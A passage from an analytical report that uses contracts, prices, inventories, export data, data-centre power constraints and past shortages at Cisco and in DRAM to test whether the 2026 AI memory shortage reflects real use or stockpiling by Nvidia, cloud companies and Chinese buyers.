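Micron's disclosures are more useful because they include amounts of money. *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that customers' financial commitments under its long-term agreements rose from $22 billion in June to $32 billion in September, while contracted future revenue rose from about $100 billion to $150 billion. The commitments therefore equal roughly 21% of contracted revenue. Most of these commitments are cash deposits. If the cash share is just over half, the deposits alone equal about 11% of contracted revenue.

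Micron forecasts revenue of $61.5 billion for its next quarter, and at that rate the $150 billion would cover only a little over seven months of memory sales. Yet finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026) reports that more than 75% of next year's output is under contract, which would be worth about $185 billion at the same rate.

The two figures are compatible if the 75% refers only to HBM, since Micron has agreements for most of its 2027 HBM, or if the $150 billion is the value of the contracted memory at minimum prices. In the second case, buyers have promised to take the volume, but Micron's revenue could still fall a long way without anyone breaking a contract.

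Samsung's statements are harder to interpret. It said in July that it was moving 60–70% of its capacity into multi-year contracts, and in October that it was negotiating with ten more customers. Samsung's percentage is higher than SK hynix's, but it is for a plan, while SK hynix's covers agreements that customers have signed, so the two companies shouldn't be ranked by these numbers.

### Nvidia's purchase commitments

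As a buyer, Nvidia publishes its supply and capacity commitments, which are purchases it has agreed to make but has not yet received. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) reports that these usually include wafers and packaging from TSMC as well as HBM. The $160 billion in the headline is the total increase in commitments during one quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Memory Stocks Surge Overnight After Nvidia More Than Doubles Purchases* reports that Nvidia said only that the increase was "primarily related to the procurement of memory".

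Dividing Nvidia's purchase commitments by its cost of sales shows how far ahead it is buying. Cost of sales is what a company spends to make the products it sells, and gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost. The October 2025 figure comes from a summary titled *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*.

| End of quarter | Commitments | Cost of sales in the quarter | Quarters covered |
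|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $15 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29 billion | 13.4 |

Over one year, Nvidia's reserved supplies grew from less than a year's worth to more than three years' worth at its current rate of use. Some of this increase comes from longer contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) lists $69 billion due in the rest of fiscal 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028), $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later.

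Higher prices also increase the total value of purchase commitments without adding any memory. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term memory agreements, and the price of HBM is about to rise steeply.

Comparing the $203 billion with what Nvidia expects to spend on the products it sells that year can help show whether it has bought too much. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. It expects revenue to be about 75% higher in fiscal 2028 than in fiscal 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

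| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 | $293.6 billion |
| Forecast for the fourth quarter | $130 billion |
| Revenue in fiscal 2027 | $423.6 billion |
| Revenue in fiscal 2028, with 75% growth | $741 billion |
| Cost of sales in fiscal 2028, at a gross margin of 72–73% | $200–208 billion |
| Commitments due in fiscal 2028 | $203 billion |

The match is very close. By this measure Nvidia has not bought more than its own forecast requires.

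The current quarter looks different because Nvidia has $69 billion of commitments due by the end of January, but at its expected margin of 71–72%, its cost of sales for the quarter would be only $36–38 billion. The extra $31–33 billion could be advance payments, parts for accelerators it will sell next year, or a reserve.

Nvidia's commitments for the five quarters to January 2028 total $272 billion, against a cost of sales of $237–245 billion. If the difference all became inventory, it would add $27–35 billion to the $32 billion that Nvidia held in July, roughly doubling it. Average quarterly revenue would also nearly double, from $96 billion to $185 billion, so inventory would stay about the same relative to sales. A growing company needs that increase in inventory, so it is no sign of hoarding.

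The match will disappear if Nvidia signs more contracts for fiscal 2028 without raising its forecast. Because the comparison is in dollars, it also can't show whether Nvidia has reserved too much HBM and too little of something else.

A rough estimate of Nvidia's HBM needs helps show whether it is stockpiling. Fubon Research, cited in Tom's Hardware's article on Nvidia's suppliers, expects Nvidia to supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026 and 12.4 million in 2028. The midpoint gives 10.3 million for 2027. At 288 GB each, those GPUs would need about 3 billion gigabytes of HBM, or 43% of likely world output. That would cost $71–78 billion at $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit. HBM commitments far above this for fiscal 2028 would suggest a reserve, but Nvidia doesn't publish them separately.

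### Whether Nvidia's forecast is right

The comparison can show that Nvidia didn't overbuy relative to its own forecast, but not that the forecast is right. The commitments and the forecast also match partly because Nvidia based the forecast on its supply. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer and now interim chief executive, told investors in August that the commitments gave the company confidence in its growth. A company that reserves a lot of memory and then predicts that it will sell everything it can build will always pass this test.

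If revenue grew by 40% in fiscal 2028 instead of 75%, cost of sales would be about $163 billion, and Nvidia would have roughly $40 billion of committed purchases it didn't need that year. Hudson Labs (2026) notes that the commitments are off-balance-sheet obligations to meet anticipated demand, so investors may see no loss until Nvidia acknowledges that it has committed to buy too much. Nvidia had a smaller loss of this kind in early 2025, when new US export rules stopped sales of the H20, a chip made for China, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations.

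The evidence for the forecast is fairly good. Nvidia says it has purchase orders for its Rubin systems from every major cloud company, and Amazon's cloud business is deploying another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028. Nvidia raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75% in November partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity, which suggests supply was still the limit.

However, Nvidia expects about a quarter of next year's business to come from AI labs that it is using its own balance sheet to support. That is around $185 billion of revenue and $51 billion of purchases. Even if these labs badly want the accelerators, they may be unable to pay for them if lenders lose confidence. Nvidia says it could redeploy the equipment to other customers, which is plausible during a shortage but much less so if several labs ran into financial trouble at the same time.

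Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huang told senior executives in August he was worried about how many wafers and how much memory Nvidia had committed to buy, while large cloud companies were turning to other accelerators. The report is second-hand, but a private worry that goes against the company's interests deserves more weight than a public forecast. Nvidia then added $111 billion of commitments in the quarter that ended in October.

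The relevant part of the $530 billion in that article's title is the $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments at the time. The total also includes cloud agreements, data-centre leases and guarantees, so it does not measure memory purchases.

### HBM and DRAM prices

In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that memory industry sources expected HBM prices to more than double. Later estimates mostly agree, though they differ by customer. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027 and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10. Nvidia's price would be 1.8 to 2 times TrendForce's 2026 average of $1.67, and the other customers' price would be 2.2 to 2.5 times that average.

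Bernstein's estimate of $53 per gigabyte works out to $6.63 per gigabit, twice what SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to pay. Estimates differ this much even for contracts already settled, so any calculation that converts HBM revenue into gigabytes needs a wide range too.

Ordinary DRAM has also become much more expensive. SK hynix's average DRAM price, which includes HBM, rose by a high-20s percentage in the third quarter of 2026 and by a similar amount in the second, for a combined increase of over 60%. Micron's DRAM prices rose by more than 60% in a single quarter, while the number of bits it shipped barely grew, according to Vellante. These are average selling prices, so part of each rise may come from selling a larger share of expensive products.

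TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise about 20% in the fourth quarter. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the brokerage Eugene expects SK hynix's average price to rise another 17% in early 2027.

High prices show that buyers want more memory than makers can supply, but not what they want it for. Suppose makers can supply 100 units. In one market, buyers want 130 units and would use them all. In another, they also want 130 but would use only 90 and stockpile the rest. The price rises by the same amount in both, although only the first market has a genuine shortage. Micron's quarter fits either market, because its nearly flat shipments show only that supply could not respond quickly.

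How fast prices are rising is a better guide to stockpiling than how high they are. A high but steady price discourages stockpiling because buying early ties up a lot of money and saves nothing. But if the price rises 17% in a quarter while borrowing and storage cost 3%, buying three months early saves about 14% of the original price, which gives buyers a reason to stockpile even if they have no fear of running out.

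The incentive to buy early is stronger for HBM, which costs 44% less at December's $1.67 per gigabit than at January's $3.00. Most buyers probably can't do this on a large scale, because memory makers control the volumes and have little reason to sell next year's memory at this year's price. But early buying is another possible reason for the $69 billion that Nvidia has due by January.

### When the spot price falls below the contract price

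Brokers and smaller companies buy memory for immediate delivery on the spot market. In a shortage, the spot price is normally above the contract price, because buyers who didn't get enough under contract compete for what is left. If the spot price falls below the contract price and stays there, some companies probably have more memory than they need and are selling it.

Suppose a server module costs $1,000 under contract and $850 on the spot market. A buyer who can postpone contract deliveries saves $150 per module by buying on the spot market instead. If many buyers postpone, their suppliers' stocks grow and the next contract price falls. Buyers first cancel the orders they placed as insurance, which they no longer need once memory is easy to find.

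A narrowing gap between spot and contract prices is weaker evidence. If the spot price stays at $1,500 while the contract price rises from $1,000 to $1,400, the gap narrows only because the contract price is catching up. A falling spot price can also mean that PC makers have stopped buying at these prices while demand from data centres has not weakened. The signal is most convincing when it appears in server DDR5 prices, lasts for more than a few weeks and comes with rising inventories at the memory makers.

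Spot prices are only indirect evidence about HBM, because makers sell it to accelerator designers by contract. Cheaper DDR5 could still improve HBM supply, even if demand for accelerators had not changed, because makers would have less reason to move wafers from HBM to DDR5.

### The fall in memory shares

Memory shares fell in the summer of 2026 and again in the autumn, when investors worried about an AI bubble and a future glut. By late August, Micron's shares were about 24% below their June peak. These falls may not be independent evidence about the shortage, even though investors lose money if they are wrong.

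But a share price depends on profits over many years. Suppose investors expect a memory maker to earn 100 in each of the next two years and 60 a year after that. If they discount future profits by 10% a year, the company is worth about 669. If they cut their expectation for the later years from 60 to 40, its value falls by about 25%, to about 504, even though expected profits for the next two years haven't changed. A sharp fall in memory shares is therefore consistent with a severe shortage in 2027 and 2028.

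Micron's results after the summer decline also illustrate the problem. In September the company reported that quarterly revenue had more than quadrupled from a year earlier and that customers had added $10 billion to their commitments.

Share price rebounds are also weak evidence of a shortage. SK hynix's shares rose almost 11% on the day it said it was sold out through 2029, and memory shares rose in August after Nvidia disclosed its purchase commitments. Investors were reacting to statements from companies with a financial interest, so the gains add little evidence beyond the statements themselves.

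Falling share prices may matter more for their effects on supply and demand than as evidence about them. SK hynix's flash-memory subsidiary, Solidigm, dropped its plan to go public because of market volatility and falling chip stocks, according to 권 and 박. The share sale would have helped pay for more production. Expensive finance could slow memory makers' expansion in the same way, and it could also stop AI labs from paying for accelerators they fully intend to use.

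## Tracing memory from the factory to running machines

Contracts and prices show what buyers asked for and paid, but a stockpile builds up only after delivery. One way to look for it is to take the memory that makers shipped and subtract everything with a known use. For any quarter or year,

HBM shipped = HBM built into accelerators + losses + change in stocks

Most losses occur when a package fails and the stacks in it become scrap. A similar balance covers all the accelerators that designers have ever shipped, leaving out retired ones:

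accelerators shipped = running + in transit + waiting for power or buildings + held in reserve

No company publishes the size of its reserve, so an analyst has to estimate the other terms and treat what is left as the reserve. The resulting figure includes the errors in all the other estimates.

### Public sources and their delays

South Korea publishes its monthly exports on the first day of the next month, so its figures are the earliest available on HBM. They don't list HBM separately, so analysts look at exports of stacked memory to Taiwan, where TSMC packages most HBM. The figures leave out Micron, which makes its HBM elsewhere. They are also in dollars, so if HBM prices doubled, the export figure could double even if the number of stacks shipped stayed the same.

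Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates accelerator deliveries from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are online. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so most of the "running" term has to be extrapolated.

Company filings report inventories, but they rarely show how much HBM or how many accelerators are waiting to be used. The memory makers report HBM together with ordinary DRAM and flash. Cloud companies count the accelerators they buy as equipment rather than inventory, and often report equipment that isn't in service yet in the same figure as unfinished buildings.

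| Term | Best public source | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM shipped | Korean export statistics | Days | No separate count of HBM, and no Micron |
| HBM shipped | Memory makers' results | About a month | Revenue, rarely volume |
| HBM built into accelerators | Epoch AI's component estimates | Four months or more | Depend on assumed production times |
| Accelerators shipped | Epoch AI's chip sales | One to two months | Wide error ranges |
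| Stocks at Nvidia and AMD | Quarterly filings | About a month | HBM is not a separate item |
| Stocks at memory makers | Quarterly filings | About a month | HBM is mixed with other memory |
| Stocks at cloud companies | Quarterly filings | About a month | Hidden among equipment and construction |
| Accelerators running | Data-centre openings | Irregular | Trackers cover less than half of AI compute |

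### The balance for 2025

Memory makers sold about $35 billion of HBM in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes $31.5 billion of it to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. That amount includes raw HBM that Nvidia and AMD had bought but not yet packaged, as well as memory in unsold chips. Both must be subtracted to find how much reached customers.

Nvidia's inventory rose from $10.1 billion in January 2025 (Game Industry Library, 2025) to $21.4 billion in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of half-finished chips already have their memory, in addition to the shares given earlier for GPUs and raw materials. If HBM also makes up about 60% of the cost of a finished chip, the average for 2025, Nvidia's January 2026 inventory contained about $9 billion of HBM, or 43% of the total. If the same share applies to the year's increase, about $4.9 billion of that increase was HBM.

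| Where the HBM went in 2025 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Accelerators that the four designers sold | 24.2 |
| Growth in Nvidia's stocks | 4.9 |
| Packaging losses, at 4% | 1.3 |
| H20 chips that Nvidia wrote down | 1.1 |
| Not traced | 3.5 |
| Total sold by memory makers | 35.0 |

The decimals only make the column add up. The first row is the $31.5 billion minus the next three rows, and it includes small changes in AMD's inventory.

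Inventory figures alone would miss the chips in the H20 row. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 stock, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips. A write-down removes the chips' value from the balance sheet but leaves the chips in the warehouse.

### How large a stockpile the errors could hide

The untraced $3.5 billion is the first place to look for a stockpile, but Epoch AI warns that it may also include memory used by other designers, stock at manufacturing partners, and errors in its own model. In 5% of simulations, the four designers used more HBM than was supplied. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this implies a 90% range of about zero to $7 billion for untraced HBM.

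The top of that range is a fifth of the year's sales, or about ten weeks of average supply. At about $14 per gigabyte (the year's sales divided by roughly 2.5 billion gigabytes), that is 500 million gigabytes, enough for 1.7 million of Nvidia's B300s. A stockpile large enough to affect the market could therefore have existed in 2025 even though no one could prove it from public data.

Google and Amazon are the most plausible holders of the untraced HBM. Epoch AI doesn't model their inventories and notes that they could hold a significant amount of unpackaged HBM. The two companies used about 14% of the year's HBM, worth $4.9 billion, so a three-month reserve would be worth around $1.2 billion, well below the untraced amount.

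Timing creates an error of similar size. In an earlier estimate, Epoch AI compared chips sold in 2025 with HBM sold from about November 2024 to November 2025, to allow for the eight-week packaging lag. This shift alone reduces the supply figure from $35 billion to $31.6 billion, a difference almost as large as the value of all the untraced HBM.

The chip counts are also uncertain. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's sales data extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after accounting for volumes Amazon had disclosed. At 96 GB per chip, that correction shifted more than 100 million gigabytes of HBM from the total attributed to known accelerators to the unexplained remainder.

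Epoch AI's model also can't serve as evidence that Nvidia holds no reserve, because it is built on the assumption that Nvidia will sell its finished and nearly finished chips within about a quarter. That assumption is sensible for estimating production when demand is strong.

Memory supply and use can also be compared, more roughly, for the third quarter of 2026. Bernstein's revenue estimates, which use Korean export data, imply that makers shipped 1.2 to 1.5 billion gigabytes. Fubon forecasts 8.2 million Nvidia GPUs for the year. Spreading these over the quarters in line with data-centre revenue, and shifting them by eight weeks, implies that Nvidia used about 0.73 billion gigabytes, including packaging losses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs at about 800,000 in the quarter, which would need another 0.16 billion gigabytes at 192 GB each.

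If all other buyers took the same share as in 2025, about 23%, the unexplained amount is between 0.04 and 0.3 billion gigabytes. Even the high figure is less than three weeks of output, and the assumptions behind it could easily be wrong by that much. The same unexplained amount every quarter for a year would be harder to dismiss as an error.

### Separating normal inventory from a reserve

A growing company has to start making next quarter's products this quarter, so its inventory is best compared with next quarter's sales rather than last quarter's. The table makes this comparison for Nvidia, using cost of sales because companies also record inventory at cost. The July 2025 inventory figure comes from Boardroom Alpha.

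| End of quarter | Inventory | Cost of sales in the next quarter | Weeks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $15.0 billion | $15.2 billion | 12.9 |
| January 2026 | $21.4 billion | $20.5 billion | 13.6 |
| April 2026 | $25.8 billion | $24.1 billion | 13.9 |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | $29.2 billion | 14.1 |

Nvidia's inventory more than doubled in a year, but it covered only about one more week of sales. Measured against sales in the quarter that had just ended, the July 2026 inventory would have appeared to cover 17 weeks. Rising memory prices increase both the value of the inventory and the later cost of sales, so they probably don't explain why coverage changed so little.

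Inventory also rises before a product launch. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, inventory grew by $5.8 billion in the quarter to July 2026 as the company prepared to introduce Vera Rubin. Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion the following quarter. If they earned Nvidia's average margin, they cost about $5 billion to make, close to the increase in inventory.

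Nvidia's inventory also rose a year earlier, from $11 billion to $15 billion, as the company prepared for larger shipments of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Revenue then grew 22% in the next quarter (S&P Global, 2025). Nvidia's explanation for its 2026 inventory is therefore believable, even though the company is not a neutral source.

However, this test misses some large stocks. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025 contained about 4% of a year's HBM output. At a production cost of $3,480 each, they were worth only $2.4 billion, or a week and a half of sales. Nvidia could hold many more idle accelerators before its total inventory looked unusual.

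When a company grows steadily, its inventories of raw materials, half-finished chips and finished goods rise together. At AMD in 2025, finished goods rose 105% and raw materials 159%, but half-finished products rose only 11%. Epoch AI points to weak demand for AMD's MI325X and to export controls on another chip, so some of the finished goods were probably products AMD had failed to sell, rather than stock held in case of a shortage.

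A reserve of HBM for future accelerators would appear under raw materials. The $1.4 billion of unpackaged HBM that Nvidia held in January 2026 was enough for roughly two weeks of its own use, or one to three weeks under Epoch AI's wider assumptions. The earlier safety-stock example gave 1.3 to 3.6 weeks for a buyer with a 16-week lead time, so Nvidia had no more than a cautious company would want. Its total inventory has since grown by almost half, and the later figures in the table don't show how much of that is unpackaged memory.

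### Accelerators waiting for electricity

An accelerator leaves its designer's inventory when it is sold, but it can then sit for months on a loading dock or in an unpowered rack. Nvidia says its largest cloud partners put Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as with the earlier Grace Blackwell systems, according to Tom's Hardware.

Short delays still leave many accelerators idle when deliveries are growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If that growth is steady, the share of all delivered compute that arrived in the last *m* months is

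share = 1 − 2^(−*m*/9)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100s.

| Time from delivery to use | Share not yet running | Out of 15 million H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 1.1 million |
| 2 months | 14% | 2.1 million |
| 3 months | 21% | 3.1 million |
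| 6 months | 37% | 5.6 million |

The difference between one month and six therefore matters far more than most plausible reserves. Nvidia's statement supports the first row, but only for its best customers and the first systems. Nvidia benefits when buyers believe its new product is easy to install, and it didn't define "production" or give the share of systems that met the schedule.

The first batch of Rubins also needed little power. Nvidia expects a 4.25-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150–200 billion of revenue for each generation of hardware. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including networking and other equipment. At those prices, $20 billion buys 150,000 to 200,000 Rubins, which need 0.4 to 0.5 gigawatts. Cloud companies could have prepared sites for that many well in advance.

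Larger volumes are harder to place. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the nine months to October 2026 was $272 billion. At the Ohio ratio of $35–47 billion per gigawatt, the products sold need about 6 to 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. At that share, the American portion of the nine months' sales would need 4 to 5.5 gigawatts.

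That is about as much as builders seem to have had under construction for the whole year. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated, according to Slashdot, that the US expected 12 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2026, with only a third of it under active construction. *AI data centre boom hits supply and power limits in the US* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 5 of at least 16 gigawatts were under construction in April. Google's and Amazon's own accelerators also need power.

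The comparison makes it doubtful that a month is the typical wait across all of Nvidia's customers. It doesn't prove that accelerators are piling up, because operators can make room by retiring older servers or filling buildings that opened earlier, and the construction counts may miss some sites.

Nvidia's figure is 40,000 Rubins per 100 megawatts, so each gigawatt of delayed data centre capacity idles 400,000 accelerators and 115 million gigabytes of HBM, or about 2.5% of 2026 output. Analysts cited by Tech Newsday expected 30–50% of the AI data centres planned for the year to be delayed or cancelled. If customers had already received accelerators for all of those sites, the idle hardware would contain 12–20% of the year's HBM. The true amount is probably much lower, because customers usually know about a delay months ahead and can send the hardware elsewhere.

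Direct evidence of waiting chips is scarce, and most of it is from 2025. That autumn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (quoted by Tunguz). He said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready. This is fairly strong evidence that the problem existed, since an executive gains little by saying that expensive equipment is sitting unused, but he didn't say how many chips were waiting.

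Fortune (2025) found finished data centres without enough power in Santa Clara, California. The developer Stack Infrastructure had four floors of empty data halls, and Digital Realty was still waiting for part of the 48 megawatts its building needed. The full 48 megawatts would power about 19,000 Nvidia Rubin accelerators. The empty halls show a shortage of electricity, but they don't show that anyone had bought accelerators to put in them.

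Nvidia's financing suggests that power is still a problem in 2026. It has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for the Ohio campus, and describes securing land, power and buildings as the next critical phase for its customers. In the quarter to July, it also gave some large customers longer to pay, and its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days. Longer terms make it cheaper to take delivery before a site is ready, though Nvidia didn't say customers were doing this.

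### Whether the running machines are busy

An accelerator that has power may still be underused. Rental prices are the quickest check, because owners can rent out spare capacity. At $2 an hour, an H100 earns up to $17,500 a year, so few owners would leave many idle for long if they could find customers. A broad fall in rental prices would suggest that supply had caught up with use.

Rental prices can also fall while every machine is busy. A Rubin has nearly six times the memory bandwidth of an H100, so once Rubins are plentiful, an H100 used to generate answers should rent for about a sixth as much as a Rubin. The fairest comparison is therefore the price of a given amount of work. Public prices mainly cover short rentals, while large customers sign contracts for years.

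A high rental price doesn't rule out a stockpile either. Accelerators in a warehouse can't be rented, so a lack of electricity can keep rents high while unused chips accumulate.

Utilisation has a similar problem. According to VectorShift, Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out and that its installed base of GPUs, including older generations, was fully utilised. This is compatible with Nadella's remark, because the installed base excludes chips that nobody has plugged in. "Fully utilised" probably means that customers had rented or reserved the machines. It can't mean that the arithmetic units were always busy, since Erdil estimates that decode uses about 17% of them. Customers could also rent or reserve machines as a precaution.

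Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of the compute that leading developers use for research, training and serving, not the compute they own. These estimates can show whether a cloud company's accelerators have gone to a developer that has work for them, but they are less useful for detecting a developer that has rented more than it needs.

Large services sometimes publish how many tokens they process. These figures measure actual activity but need to be compared with capacity. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year before November 2026, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. If a service's capacity grew at the world rate on both measures and its tokens tripled over that year, its use would have risen by 15% relative to arithmetic capacity but fallen by 35% relative to capacity to run agents.

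Tokens also differ in how much memory traffic they require. A token in a long agent task can require far more than one in a short answer from a small model. Companies can raise their token totals by adding AI summaries to products that people already use, and the totals leave out training. A year in which tokens grew much more slowly than capacity would be a warning sign, but fast growth alone is weak evidence that memory is in full use.

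Revenue from outside customers is harder to inflate. TechRadar's opinion article recommends it as a test of demand because chipmakers now invest in companies that buy their chips. But this revenue arrives late and doesn't capture research, which uses a lot of compute before it earns anything.

### China's stockpile

SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies bought 7 million Samsung stacks in December 2024, just before the US export controls. Epoch AI assumes that most were 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, which would bring the total to 112 million gigabytes, worth $1.3–1.7 billion.

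That is more than half of the world's average monthly HBM sales in that quarter. Samsung can hardly have made that much in a month while also supplying other customers, so it probably sold from stock. A jump in shipments can therefore mean existing memory has moved from one warehouse to another.

The balance shows this stockpile mostly in hindsight. Buyers other than the four US designers took about 36% of the world's HBM by value in the last quarter of 2024, worth $2.65 billion. Their share had been 32–36% all year, so the quarter stood out only in dollars. The later drop in their share to 15%, and in their purchases to $940 million, is stronger evidence of stockpiling. Export controls explain much of that drop.

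The purchases were precautionary but sensible, and the memory was eventually used. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four 16 GB stacks, so 7 million stacks were enough for 1.75 million accelerators. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments at 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, a year after the controls took effect. China made almost no HBM at the time, so much of the memory in those chips probably came from the stockpile.

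Some of these accelerators are now running. Epoch AI describes a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that uses Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

If four stacks support 0.3 to 0.4 of an H100's arithmetic, Huawei's shipments in late 2025 required 1.3 to 1.8 million stacks a quarter. At that rate, the December purchases would last roughly four to five quarters, or less if other Chinese designers held some of them. Huawei would have needed another source of memory during 2026, unless it had also saved stacks from earlier purchases.

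## Checking the indicators against earlier shortages

These indicators can be checked against four earlier shortages: network equipment in 2000–2001, DRAM in 2017–2019, most kinds of chips in 2020–2022, and Nvidia's H100 accelerators in 2023–2024. All but the H100 shortage ended in a glut.

### Network equipment, 2000–2001

Cisco was short of some components in 2000. It stocked up on parts with long lead times and signed purchase commitments for others, according to its annual report (Cisco, 2001). Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2001) gives sales of $6.75 billion for the quarter to January 2001, 55% more than a year earlier. Sales fell 30% the next quarter, to $4.73 billion (Cisco, 2001). The company wrote off $2.25 billion of surplus stock and commitments, equal to 89% of its January inventory.

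Cisco's quarterly sales fell to a low of $4.3 billion and recovered to $4.8 billion by the spring of 2002 (Cisco, 2002). By that measure, about 71% of the peak demand was real. Inflated orders can't explain all of the other 29%, because many customers were internet and telecoms companies that cut their spending, so some of the lost demand had been genuine. The shortage ended mainly because use fell and customers withdrew orders, and new supply contributed little.

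Cisco's order book gave no useful warning of the crash. Cisco (2001) reported that orders due to ship within 90 days fell from $3.40 billion in September 2000 to $2.03 billion a year later. But these orders mostly moved with sales, equalling 52% of a quarter's sales before the crash and 46% after it. Customers could cancel without a significant penalty, and Cisco acknowledged that those facing long waits might place the same order through several sales channels.

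Inventory was more informative. Between July 2000 and January 2001, Cisco's raw materials grew from $145 million to $941 million, while finished goods grew only 23%. In July, total inventory covered 6.7 weeks of the next quarter's cost of sales. By January it covered almost 13 weeks, even if sales stayed level. Sales had also risen just 3.5% from the previous quarter, a slowdown that wasn't visible in the 55% annual growth. Cisco announced the write-off in April, so a careful reader of the January accounts would have had less than two months' warning.

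Nvidia's inventory covered 13 to 14 weeks throughout the year to July 2026, so the level that signaled trouble at Cisco is normal at Nvidia. The warning sign at Cisco was the rapid change in inventory rather than its level.

### DRAM, 2017–2019

Server DRAM became scarce in the third quarter of 2017, when North American data-centre operators built more than memory makers had expected, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Prices Keep Climbing; Supply Remains Tight in 1Q18* (2018). A 32 GB module cost about $300 in early 2018.

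The best early sign of the turn was the fulfilment rate, the share of customers' orders that suppliers fill. At 80%, customers order 125 units for every 100 they receive. The table combines TrendForce's *3Q18 Contract Price Hike for Server DRAM Limited Due to Improved Supply* (2018) and *Server DRAM Contract Prices to Fall by Over 20% QoQ in 1Q19* (2019).

| Period | Fulfilment rate | Orders per 100 units of supply | Server DRAM contract price |
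|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Just over 80% | Nearly 125 | 1–2% rise forecast for the next quarter |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 | 90% | 111 | Falling |
| First quarter of 2019 | 120% | 83 | Down more than 20% |

If supply stayed level, orders fell by a quarter in the three months to early 2019. By June 2018, the fulfilment rate had been rising for several quarters, and price increases had slowed from 10% over the first half of the year. Both changes came one or two quarters before prices fell. But these warning signs are clearer in hindsight, because TrendForce still expected customers to keep stocking up until the end of the year.

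Final use kept growing throughout. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, from December 2018, attribute the weakness to customers who had built up extra stock while prices were rising and were now using it up. In January 2019, TrendForce found that the big North American data-centre operators held at least five to six weeks of server memory, about twice the normal amount.

That is an excess of roughly three weeks. Using it up over six months would cut purchases by about 12%, close to the low double-digit percentage fall in DRAM shipments that Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2019) report for one quarter. Prices fell by more than 20% in the same quarter, and Gartner (2019) forecast a 42% fall for the year. A surplus worth about 6% of a year's use, together with growing supply, was enough to cause a slump.

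Nearly all of the earlier demand was therefore real, in that customers eventually used the memory, though they had bought some of it early. Micron estimated that in 2019 its customers' use of memory would grow a few percentage points faster than their purchases. By June, cloud companies' stocks were close to normal and Micron's shipments to them were growing again, according to AllMind's *Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019).

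Suppliers' inventories were a late warning sign. Micron's rose from 107 to 134 days of sales, but it reported this in March 2019, when prices had already been falling for months. SEMI's *How Much Further to Bottom of this Memory Cycle?* (2019) describes a better measure, which subtracts the annual growth of memory makers' inventories from the annual growth of their sales. If sales grow 60% and inventories grow 20%, the index is 40. The index peaked in the second half of 2017, about a year before sales dropped below the previous year's level. However, because it averages four quarters, a peak is visible only some time afterwards. A decline from an exceptional peak may also mean only that growth is slowing.

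### The general chip shortage and the glut of 2022–2023

In the shortage that began in 2020, some companies had memory but lacked the other parts they needed to use it. In the summer of 2022, Micron still expected strong data-centre demand for the rest of the year. It also said that some makers of business servers wanted to reduce their memory stocks, partly because they were short of other components (Micron, 2022).

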